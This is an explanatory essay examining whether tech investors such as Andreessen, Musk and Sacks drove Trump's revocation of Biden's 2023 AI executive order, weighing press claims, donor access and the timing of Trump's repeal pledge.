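# Did the "tech right" drive the repeal of Biden's AI executive order?

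## The order, its revocation and the claim about who was behind it

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was President Joe Biden's main policy on AI. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Many journalists connected the revocation with the technology investors and founders who had backed Trump's campaign, a group commentators often call the "tech right". They repeatedly named Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla; and David Sacks, an investor whom Trump made his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Judging whether the group caused the repeal, or wanted it and would have got it anyway, requires knowing what the order did, when Trump decided to end it, and what journalists claimed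 about the group's role.

### What the Biden order did

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It relies on powers the president already has under the Constitution or an existing law, so Congress does not vote on it. A successor can therefore revoke it by signing another order, and a new president from the other party usually revokes several. In January 2021, Biden revoked a group of Trump's first-term orders on regulation. Trump later reversed that move in the same document that revoked Biden's AI order.

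Most of the Biden order assigned work to the government itself. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, says the order "primarily applies to the government, rather than the private sector". The full text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), begins with eight principles and then sets deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and for "red-teaming", or attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice on AI and cybersecurity for financial institutions.

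Section 4.2, by contrast, applied to private companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A company had to tell the government its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of its red-team tests, but it did not need permission to release a model.

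The order left the exact technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce and set temporary thresholds until then. A model fell under the reporting requirement if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

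Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry, to require these reports. Analysts at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, drew attention to that choice. Before Biden made reporting compulsory, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made public commitments welcoming outside oversight, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, an Associated Press report that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

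The order also covered issues that had little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. It committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights" through AI policy, warned of discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare, and sought ways of labelling AI-generated content. The Republican Party's 2024 platform accused the order of hindering innovation and of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and the second accusation presumably referred to this part of the order. Someone could object to the paperwork for large models without caring about the civil rights language, or the reverse, so it matters which complaint a given critic was making.

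### What was left of it by January 2025

The 270-day assignments were due in late July 2024, and most of the agencies' work was over by the inauguration. The Associated Press reported on 22 January that the agencies had finished their studies of AI's effects on areas such as cybersecurity, education, workplaces and public benefits. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the AP that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". Givens also pointed out that much of it built on themes from Trump's first term, when Trump had signed two AI orders.

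The reporting requirement was still in force because it was ongoing. It is hard to say how much companies had to do in practice to comply. In July 2024 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, was not aware of any company that had crossed the computing threshold, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Six months later the public still knew little about how the confidential exchanges between companies and the government worked.

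The order could also have led to further rules. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to write AI safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and officials then had 240 days to take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. If the department kept to its timetable, the second period ended in late December 2024, less than a month before Trump took office. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Kevin Frazier (2025) described the loss more broadly, as a reversal of the effort to build up government testing of the most advanced models.

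The repeal was therefore a smaller gain than some coverage suggested, though an investor might reasonably have cared more about which companies the thresholds would cover in a few years than about which they covered in 2024. Not every technology executive who embraced Trump saw the order as a threat. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, told the Associated Press that it was too long, but he declined to name anything harmful in it and said there were parts "that we strongly agree with".

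### Two orders, three days apart

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January by signing Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (the rescission order). The AI order was one of the 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda it listed, which covered subjects including Covid-19, climate, immigration and diversity programmes. The rescission order set no AI policy, and on 21 January Frazier wrote that Trump had yet to announce an AI order.

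On 23 January, after the Biden order had already been revoked, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It called for an action plan within 180 days and for AI free from ideological bias. It also directed officials to review what agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend or rewrite anything that conflicted with the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

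People easily confuse the revocation of Biden's order with the order that replaced it. White House staff did so in their fact sheet for the replacement order on 23 January, where they wrote of revoking the Biden order, though Trump had revoked it three days earlier. An adviser such as Sacks might have shaped the replacement order or the action plan while in office, but that would not show who persuaded Trump to revoke the Biden order.

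The AI order seems to have been revoked partly in a partisan sweep, as the length of the 20 January list suggests, but the sweep was selective. David Shepardson (2025) noted in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, a Reuters report, that Trump had left alone a second AI order, which Biden had signed only a week before to support the building of data centres. Its late date does not explain why Trump kept it, because the list included an order that Biden signed on 16 January. The Associated Press reported that when Trump was asked about the data-centre order the day after the revocations, he did not seem familiar with it but said it sounded like something he would like. So somebody, quite possibly staff, appears to have chosen which of Biden's AI orders to revoke and which to keep, though neither news agency named a person.

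Some of the Biden order's ideas returned after it was revoked. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government oversight of advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the Biden order. While the administration was still discussing such a measure, Casey Newton described it in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* as reviving an idea that Trump's officials had once mocked.

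### Who counts as the "tech right"

Richard Hanania proposed the label "tech right" for a set of wealthy and outspoken technology figures in the 2023 essay *Understanding the Tech Right*. *The First Tech Right*, a notice on RealClearBooks, suggests that Hanania coined it. By Hanania's definition, the group's members share the right's acceptance of inequality and the left's openness to change. They favour free markets, dislike "wokeness" and are not conservative in any traditional sense. The examples include Musk, Andreessen, Sacks, the investor Peter Thiel and the cryptocurrency investor Balaji Srinivasan.

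When Hanania's essay appeared in 2023, belonging to the tech right did not imply a connection to Trump. The essay listed Musk and Sacks as supporters of Ron DeSantis, who was then Trump's rival for the Republican nomination. Hanania's definition also did not include hostility to AI regulation, and he wrote that some members thought the "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, had a good argument. Showing that a member of the tech right opposed the Biden order therefore requires separate evidence about that person.

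Others have disputed who belongs to the tech right, or the label itself. In an essay on jasmi.news from around the start of 2025, the writer Jasmine Sun complained that left-wing commentators include founders because founders are bosses. Sun suspected that many of the technology people who defended skilled immigration against Trump's nationalist supporters lean Democratic and voted for Kamala Harris. Sun saw the tech right as one faction in a wider "progress coalition" that crosses party lines and wants faster innovation. Srinivasan, whom Hanania had counted as a member, objected to the label in an interview that Benjamin Teitelbaum discussed for the Illiberalism Studies Program before the 2024 election. Srinivasan argued that "tech right" describes only a position relative to the Democrats of the moment, and that after the election the same people might be to the internationalist left of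 the Republicans. According to Teitelbaum, Srinivasan thought "counter-elite" was a more durable name.

I doubt that any definition will settle this, but we can assess the claim about the repeal without settling it. The claim concerns a narrower group, the investors and founders who moved to the right, mostly backed Trump in 2024, and might have been able to influence him.

### What the press accounts assert

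The claim that the tech right was behind the repeal has three versions. The weakest is that the tech right opposed the Biden order and welcomed its end. A stronger version is that it also had some influence, either by reinforcing Trump's promise to repeal the order or by changing the promise's content. The strongest is that the order would have survived without the tech right. Journalists seldom said which version they meant, and much of the coverage implies a connection by placing two facts side by side.

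In July 2024, soon after Trump chose JD Vance as his running mate, Newton published a column in Platformer, a newsletter on technology and democracy. Its subheading listed billionaire donors, a new policy framework and Trump's vice-presidential pick as forces that "promise to steamroll the AI safety movement". This predicts the movement's defeat and attributes it partly to donors, which puts it near the middle claim. But it does not credit donors with the promise to repeal the order, which was already in the Republican platform.

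Other coverage from that month could suggest either that the investors shaped Trump's promise or that the promise won them over. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) explains the promise in Andreessen's words, saying that Trump understood America had to beat China. Andreessen is interpreting the promise there, but a hasty reader could take him for its source. The headline of Fast Company's *How Biden’s AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* suggests the opposite direction. On that account, Biden's policies and Trump's offer of a hands-off approach won over the investors, so the promise is part of the reason for their support. The two stories can both be true, since a candidate may make a promise, gain backers by it and then find it harder to drop, but together they support only the middle claim.

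Trump called AI dangerous and scary in February 2024, and the NonZero Newsletter saw a "change of heart" after he gained firm backing from Silicon Valley figures around Vance. This sequence would be good evidence that they influenced Trump's tone, but it starts too late to show that they drove the repeal. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump was signalling he would scrap the order soon after Biden signed it.

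The most pointed version before the election appeared in The New York Review of Books. The essayist wrote that to understand why technology moguls supported Trump, one should read the platform's passage on cryptocurrency and AI. Taken literally, this means the promise attracted the moguls' support, as Fast Company also argued. But the essayist also called American politics transactional, recalled Trump's request for a billion dollars from the oil and gas industry, and cited a survey in which more than 70 per cent of Americans, across both parties, favoured safety standards for AI. The essayist concluded that "public concern is no match for corporate dollars". In this account money seems to buy the policy, which is at least the middle claim and leans towards the strong one. The survey is fair evidence against the idea that voters demanded the repeal, but it does not point to the tech right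 in particular, because trade associations and Republican politicians had also attacked the order. The essayist also reported a statement by Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, that Trump wrote the platform's words himself.

Coverage of the repeal was more cautious. The Associated Press called it the fulfilment of a campaign promise. Its reporters wrote that Andreessen and other Trump backers had heavily criticised the government's scrutiny of AI models, and they linked the platform's language to complaints by Musk and other allies about "woke AI", meaning chatbots that reflect liberal biases. Those statements support the weak claim, and the link to the platform suggests the middle one. In *Trump throws out Biden’s AI executive order*, a short piece for GZERO Media, Scott Nover (2025) reported the repeal and then remarked that Trump had surrounded himself with "Silicon Valley types",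 naming Sacks and Musk, but stated no cause. Shepardson's Reuters report explained the repeal by the platform pledge and mentioned no technology backers.

A Platformer column looking back at 2025 used firmer language, saying that the administration's "embrace of the tech right" had shown up quickly in its policy proposals, above all on AI. This claim is causal, but it is about the general direction of policy and would fit the replacement order better than the rescission order.

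The strong claim depends on three further premises that this material does not establish. First, these backers must have objected to the Biden order itself, not only to Biden or to regulation in general. Second, they must have reached Trump, or whoever drafted his promises, before he committed himself, since a donor who arrived later could have reinforced the promise but not caused it. Third, Trump must have been willing to keep the order if they had said nothing. This last premise is the hardest to support, because a new Republican president had ordinary partisan reasons to revoke the order and needed only a signature to do so. Evidence that Trump wavered after making the promise, and that these backers held him to it, would greatly strengthen the claim. Evidence that he made a firm promise before he had their support would seriously weaken it.

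## What Andreessen, Musk and Sacks said and what access they had

Marc Andreessen opposed AI regulation before Biden issued his AI order. He warned against it in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI will save the world", as TechCrunch (2024) pointed out when he later made claims about Biden's officials. By July 2023 he was also arguing that China wanted AI for authoritarian control at home and would sell the same tools to other governments (Fortune, 2023). A year later he used this argument to explain his support for Trump.

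On 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder, and listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he considered enemies. The manifesto embarrassed some who shared his optimism. *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) described an industry trying to rescue techno-optimism from him. The manifesto is good evidence of his general attitude, but he wrote it without having seen the order.

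His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the order within days in a letter to Biden, published on 3 November 2023. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz signed it, along with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. They feared that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model would bring small companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, under the reporting requirement. LeCun was an outspoken critic of Trump, so the objection was not confined to the right. The letter also contained a claim that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding how AI models reach their conclusions, which Carmack and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later admitted was false.

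In December 2023, the same month Trump publicly pledged to cancel the order, Horowitz announced that the firm would begin backing political candidates of any party, judging them only on technology. He and Andreessen repeated this in "The Little Tech Agenda", published on 5 July 2024, and endorsed Trump on their podcast eleven days later. On the episode's page on the firm's website, *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) promised to compare the two candidates' policies on cryptocurrency, AI and tax.

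AI does not seem to have been Andreessen's deciding reason for backing Trump. Fortune quoted him calling a tax proposal from Biden's Treasury the "final straw". It would have taxed very wealthy people each year on the rising value of assets they had not sold, and Andreessen thought it would put an end to start-ups and venture capital. He and Horowitz had also invested heavily in cryptocurrency and were furious with its regulator. Both men opposed the AI order, but it was one of several grievances.

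### Their arguments against the order's text

On the podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz said they had told the Biden administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than regulating its uses, could lead to a ban on certain kinds of higher mathematics. Andreessen said an official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics for AI. The concern about a ban has some basis, since an AI model is a mathematical object and Biden's order set its threshold by counting arithmetic operations. But a company that passed the threshold only had to report. The official's supposed remark is plausible as history, because the United States did keep nuclear weapons research secret by law, but the order classified no mathematics.

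Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes Horowitz comparing Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that drives at 500 miles an hour. He also worried that fear of some future machine would stop AI from tutoring children, though nothing in the order stopped a company from selling a tutoring program.

Their preference for regulating how AI is used is reasonable, and some of Biden's regulators were already doing that. In a July 2024 article that Bored Reading reposted, Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge gave the example of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had told lenders they must give a proper reason for refusing credit even when an AI model had made the decision.

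The charge that the order would create a cartel is more serious. Andreessen said the administration would "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI", referring to the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates production. A regulation can protect large companies if smaller ones can't afford to comply. However, the reporting requirement applied to companies training models at enormous expense, and a start-up below the threshold did not have to report. The order also directed agencies to promote competition in AI, watch for concentrated control of key inputs such as chips and data, and create opportunities for small businesses. In January 2024 Biden's aides held a listening session on competition in AI with officials from the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. The White House (2024) said in its account that it would apply antitrust law to new industries as they developed.

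The treatment of open-source models is a better test, because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in companies such as Mistral that publish their models. The order directed the Commerce Department to study whether publishing powerful models was too dangerous. On 30 July 2024, two weeks after the podcast, the department advised against restricting such models for the time being, so Biden's officials turned down an opportunity to build the cartel.

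The worry is still defensible as a prediction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, and an investor could easily see compulsory reports as a step towards licences. Horowitz also complained that the White House thought only a few companies would ever be able to produce large models, and had apparently never heard of distillation, a method of training a small model on a larger one's output. He may have been right that a threshold based on computing power would become a poor measure of ability. But that would have made the order easier to escape, so it is an odd objection for the order's opponents to make.

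Their remaining argument was that regulation would help China. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report of the repeal quoted Andreessen objecting to the idea that Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. The order did impose a burden on American developers that Chinese developers did not face, but it was small in 2024, when Biden's science adviser knew of no company that had yet crossed the threshold. Another provision, aimed at foreign rivals, directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Andreessen's argument depends almost entirely on what he expected later administrations to add.

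### The disputed meetings

After the election, Andreessen gave a much more alarming account of what Biden's officials had told him. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that meetings in the spring of 2024 were "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in". He said officials had laid out a plan for a few large AI companies under full government control and told him not to bother with start-ups. He repeated the story in December to Bari Weiss of The Free Press, saying AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist".

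The Washington Examiner described Andreessen as walking out of the door and endorsing Trump, which compresses the events. He endorsed Trump in July and said at the time that the tax proposal was his final straw. But he had already told the story about classified physics that month, so he did not make up the whole account after Trump won.

Andreessen did not say who had made the remarks. TechCrunch noted that outsiders did not know whom he had met or how the others would remember it. On the July podcast, he and Horowitz named officials they had met while lobbying: Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce. In the passages that Techdirt quotes, they did not attribute the threat to any of the three.

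No official who was in the room seems to have replied in the press. The closest thing to a reply is Ezra Klein's New York Times interview with Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser (Klein, 2025, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*). Klein said that Andreessen had criticised the administration even though it had done little to hold the technology back, and asked whether the policy debate was about anything. Buchanan answered that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He said Biden's team had tried to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, that would leave its successors well placed to decide. He neither confirmed nor denied Andreessen's story, but he described an administration without a long-term plan, which is hard to reconcile with a settled scheme to pick two or three winners.

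Weiss also asked Altman about the story, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman disputed it, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. He too had an interest in the answer, and his company would presumably have been one of the winners. Sacks sided with Andreessen. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported in March that Sacks had shared the clip and said the officials responsible had since gone to work for the AI company Anthropic. Sacks gave no sign of having attended the meetings.

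I can only guess, but I think some official speculated about a heavily controlled industry and Andreessen took this for a decision. His account matters less to the question of the repeal than the publicity suggests. If every word of it is accurate, it explains why he became more determined in the spring of 2024, several months after Trump's pledge.

### Andreessen's money and his time with Trump

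Andreessen had always supported Democrats before 2024, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, which lists his support for candidates from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence, reports that in the 2024 campaign he gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a group that could raise unlimited sums to support Trump, and $844,600 to the Trump 47 Committee, which raised money jointly for the campaign and the Republican Party. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, spent about nine times as much, $47 million, on groups supporting crypto-friendly candidates of both parties. In October 2024 Horowitz, who had backed Trump, told the firm's staff that he and his wife would also donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris, an old friend.

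Andreessen and Horowitz's best-documented access to Trump before the election was a dinner. Andreessen said on the podcast that they had spent three hours with him at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, ten days earlier, probably in the first week of July. The two then read aloud on the podcast the platform's promise to repeal the order. Horowitz said they had discussed it with Trump, and Andreessen added that they had "confirmed all this".

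Techdirt's conclusion that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner goes beyond the quoted words, since people usually confirm something that already exists. The conversation could have affected the platform's wording or emphasis, because the Republicans published it on 8 July, only days after the dinner. But it could not have produced a pledge that Trump had made seven months earlier.

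There may have been earlier, informal contact. Horowitz said that he and Andreessen had got to know Trump's daughter Ivanka and her husband Jared Kushner, and that Ivanka and her children had recently stayed at his house. He did not say when the friendship began, and he did not connect it with AI policy.

Andreessen's access to Trump increased greatly after the election. Fortune (2024) reported in December that he had spent about half his time since the vote at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and was helping the president-elect with policy. He was therefore well placed to help decide what would follow the Biden order. He could also have reminded Trump to revoke it, though Trump may not have needed reminding.

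### Musk

Elon Musk is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the claim that the tech right drove the repeal, because he had spent years warning that AI was dangerous. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 13 September 2023, while Biden's staff were working on AI policy, he discussed the subject with senior aides at the White House, as Fortune (2024) reported from visitor logs and an official's account. He did not meet Biden, with whom he was on bad terms.

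On 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order, Musk attended an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. He told reporters that he wanted a third-party "referee" who could observe the leading AI companies and raise the alarm. The order's reporting requirement gave the government something like the observing part of that role.

In August 2024, after endorsing Trump, Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. The bill used the Biden order's computing threshold for expensive models but required far more of their developers, who would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and face state lawsuits if they failed in their duties and serious harm followed. According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen Horowitz paid a lobbying firm $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to lobby against the bill. California's governor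 vetoed it. So Musk and Andreessen, two of the men whom journalists most often credited with the repeal, were on opposite sides of that year's main fight over AI safety law. In December, Fortune (2024) cited Musk's support for the bill as a reason for uncertainty about what Trump would do.

People usually connect Musk with the repeal through his complaint about woke AI. Since 2022 he had accused AI companies of training their systems to be politically correct at the expense of truth, and in 2023 he founded his own company, xAI. The Associated Press made this connection but also noted that the Biden order did not restrict free speech. The order's civil rights provisions did not specify what political views chatbots should express, though a politician could easily have attached Musk's complaint to the order. The AP report quotes no statement by Musk about the order itself, and his general views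 on AI do not show what he thought of it.

Musk also had a business interest that conflicted with his record on AI safety. In September 2024, xAI began operating a cluster of about 100,000 advanced chips in Memphis, Tennessee, roughly the size at which the order required owners to report to the government. That gave him a possible reason to want the order repealed, but hardly a strong one, because he was supporting a stricter bill at the time.

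Musk clearly had access to Trump. He endorsed him on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman shot at Trump in Pennsylvania, and spent more than $250 million supporting him and other Republicans in the election. In November Trump chose Musk to help lead the Department of Government Efficiency, a project to cut federal spending and regulation. But Musk's endorsement came five days after the Republican platform, and although he spent the most of the three men to help Trump win, he had also publicly shown the most sympathy for regulating advanced AI.

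### Sacks

David Sacks had contact with Trump slightly earlier. On 6 June 2024 he endorsed Trump in a post on X and, with the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, held a fundraiser for him in San Francisco that reportedly raised about $12 million. In the post he gave four reasons, none of which was AI: the economy, the war in Ukraine and foreign policy generally, the border, and the prosecutions of Trump.

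Two weeks later Trump appeared on All-In, the podcast that Sacks and Palihapitiya host with two other investors. One of them, Jason Calacanis, asked Trump to promise that American companies could bring in more of the world's best people. Trump said that foreigners who graduated from American colleges should automatically receive a green card, which gives permanent residence. His campaign quickly narrowed the offer to thoroughly vetted graduates. The exchange shows that an interviewer with this kind of access could get Trump to endorse an idea without making it policy.

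Trump named Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency on 5 December 2024. He said Sacks would make America the leader in both fields and steer it away from "Big Tech bias and censorship". He did not mention the Biden order. Sacks left the job in 2026 for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

There is little evidence that Sacks campaigned against the order before his appointment. The Associated Press did not mention him in its report of the repeal, and GZERO named him only as one of the people around Trump. He may well have disliked the order, since he later defended the account given by its fiercest critic. But he supported Ron DeSantis in 2023, so he was unlikely to persuade Trump of anything that year.

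### What the access can explain

Trump's technology supporters held different positions on the order when they arrived in Washington. Alexandr Wang of Scale strongly agreed with parts of it but still came for Trump's inaugural celebrations. He praised the new administration's start and looked forward to "deep collaboration between industry and government". Like others who had worked with Biden's officials, he hoped to guide Trump towards fewer restrictions.

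Perhaps some of them mainly wanted to be consulted. When the journalist Tim Miller asked why technology investors were so upset with Biden and so tolerant of Trump, Calacanis replied that Biden "didn't return their calls". He was explaining other people's motives, but the July 2024 podcast gives his explanation some support. Horowitz and Andreessen complained on it that Biden would not see them and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least six requests for a meeting. If access was the attraction, a supporter could be delighted with Trump without having changed any of Trump's decisions.

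The Revolving Door Project calls the repeal an action "urged by Andreessen and his tech cohort". That description fits Andreessen, who denounced the order publicly and discussed its repeal with Trump in person, but it fits Musk much less well. It also doesn't establish whether Trump needed any urging. Andreessen had the chance to make his case at a three-hour dinner, but showing that he persuaded Trump would require evidence that Trump had been undecided or had held a different view beforehand.

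Andreessen's firm eventually gained the kind of influence that the strong claim requires. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that, as of February 2026, senior White House officials regularly called the firm before anyone else outside government when considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. But when Trump made his pledge in December 2023, Andreessen and Horowitz had just sent their objections to Biden in an open letter.

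## Where the promise to repeal came from

Thirty-three days after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it. By then lobbyists, a libertarian campaign group and several investors had attacked it. Trump could have picked up the idea from any of them, or from none of them.

Lobbyists were the first to object to the order. On the day Biden signed it, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, called it a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy". He predicted in NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* that it would keep new companies out of the market and endanger America's technological lead. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument to Biden four days later.

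Other investors and executives soon joined in. The week after the signing, the Portland Press Herald quoted Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warning against rules that "only the largest firms can satisfy". Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote that "AI regulation is a terrible idea".

On 14 November the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of the Koch family's political network, filed requests for government records on the order to find out why Biden had used emergency powers to regulate AI. According to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023), the requests were part of a wider project on presidents' abuse of such powers. But one of the group's analysts also said that the order risked stifling innovation and letting China catch up. Free-market conservatives were therefore making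 two of the arguments later associated with Andreessen before Trump promised to repeal the order.

### The pledge at Cedar Rapids

Trump made the promise on 2 December 2023 at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, six weeks before the state's Republican caucuses. "When I'm re-elected, I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order," he said. He also said he would ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech "on day one".

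Trump's stated reason was censorship. *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order*, an article on the conservative news site The Post Millennial, reports that in the build-up to the promise he told the crowd that Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had admitted that week to "weaponizing" AI against Americans for their political speech. The article quotes no such admission from Mayorkas, only a statement about using AI responsibly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* treats the accusation as a claim and connects it with an existing Republican complaint about federal money for iVerify, a United Nations programme that helps countries identify misinformation. Trump does not mention start-ups, investors, innovation or China in either report.

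Trump attacked the order as censorship, but that may not have been his real reason for opposing it. An investor who wanted the order gone for commercial reasons would not have objected to that argument. The date of the promise is better evidence than its wording. Sacks, Musk and Andreessen endorsed Trump at least six months after the rally, so their endorsements cannot have prompted the promise. Someone in their circle could have spoken to Trump privately in November 2023, but that is conjecture.

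The Koch network is not an obvious source either. Its political arm had endorsed Nikki Haley, one of Trump's rivals, four days before the rally. Trump may have opposed the order without outside persuasion, because Biden had just signed it.

### The campaign against the order in early 2024

Republican politicians took up the cause over the winter. *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024), a Politico report of 26 January, described an effort by senators, think tanks and technology lobbyists to remove the parts of the order that affected industry. Staff for Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, were considering changes to the Defense Production Act to weaken the order. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he was working with Cruz on this. By then the Koch-linked group had sued the Commerce Department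 for its records, and Szabo predicted that the courts would rebuke Biden.

In February, 20 state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce. Shaw (2024), in *State AGs warn Biden AI order could centralize control over tech*, reported that they feared officials would use the reporting requirement to find out who was building AI models and pressure them to do what the administration wanted, for instance by censoring answers in the name of fighting disinformation. They also argued that the order would "further entrench large tech incumbents". The letter made both Trump's complaint about censorship and the investors' complaint about a cartel, five months before the Republicans put both free speech and innovation in their platform.

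Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, made the fullest legal argument in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), his written testimony for a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March that the Republicans titled "White House Overreach on AI". Congress passed the Defense Production Act to help the government obtain goods it needs for defence, usually by giving its contracts priority or paying to expand factories. Chilson argued that requiring reports from AI companies produces nothing and might discourage production. He added that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills. Lastly, the act is an emergency power, and he saw no emergency in a field that America led, especially as the order imposed "ongoing" duties with no end date.

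Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the administration had used the Defense Production Act because AI raised a real national security concern. A section of the act lets the president require reports and inspect company records. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) accepted that Biden could plausibly have relied on this section. But it covers information needed to administer the act or study an industry's capacity, and Mehra thought the order went beyond that. Mehra also thought Trump had stretched the act when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic.

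Even if the critics were right about the law, their argument applied only to the reporting requirement. Chilson accepted that Biden had solid grounds for telling agencies how to manage their own use of AI. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal" but welcomed the order's provisions on the government's AI workforce. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, also read out testimony from witnesses the Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing, one of whom had called the order and a related memo "important steps". A Republican president who agreed with Mace could have deleted section 4.2 and kept much of the rest.

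The investors were also active in Washington during these months. In February, Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Chatterjee and Bordelon ended their report with Horowitz's promise to fund candidates who shared his views, which they saw as giving lawmakers a financial incentive to slow regulation. Chilson cited an open letter against the order from technologists, academics and investors in his testimony. The conservative and investor campaigns therefore overlapped, and Republican arguments about innovation cannot all be treated as independent of Silicon Valley. But the constitutional objections had their own advocates, and Trump had already promised to repeal the order.

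### The platform and its authors

In their platform, published on 8 July 2024, the Republicans promised to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. They kept the free speech argument from the Cedar Rapids speech but put a new one first, that the order harmed innovation. They dropped the accusation against Mayorkas and the promise to ban AI censorship.

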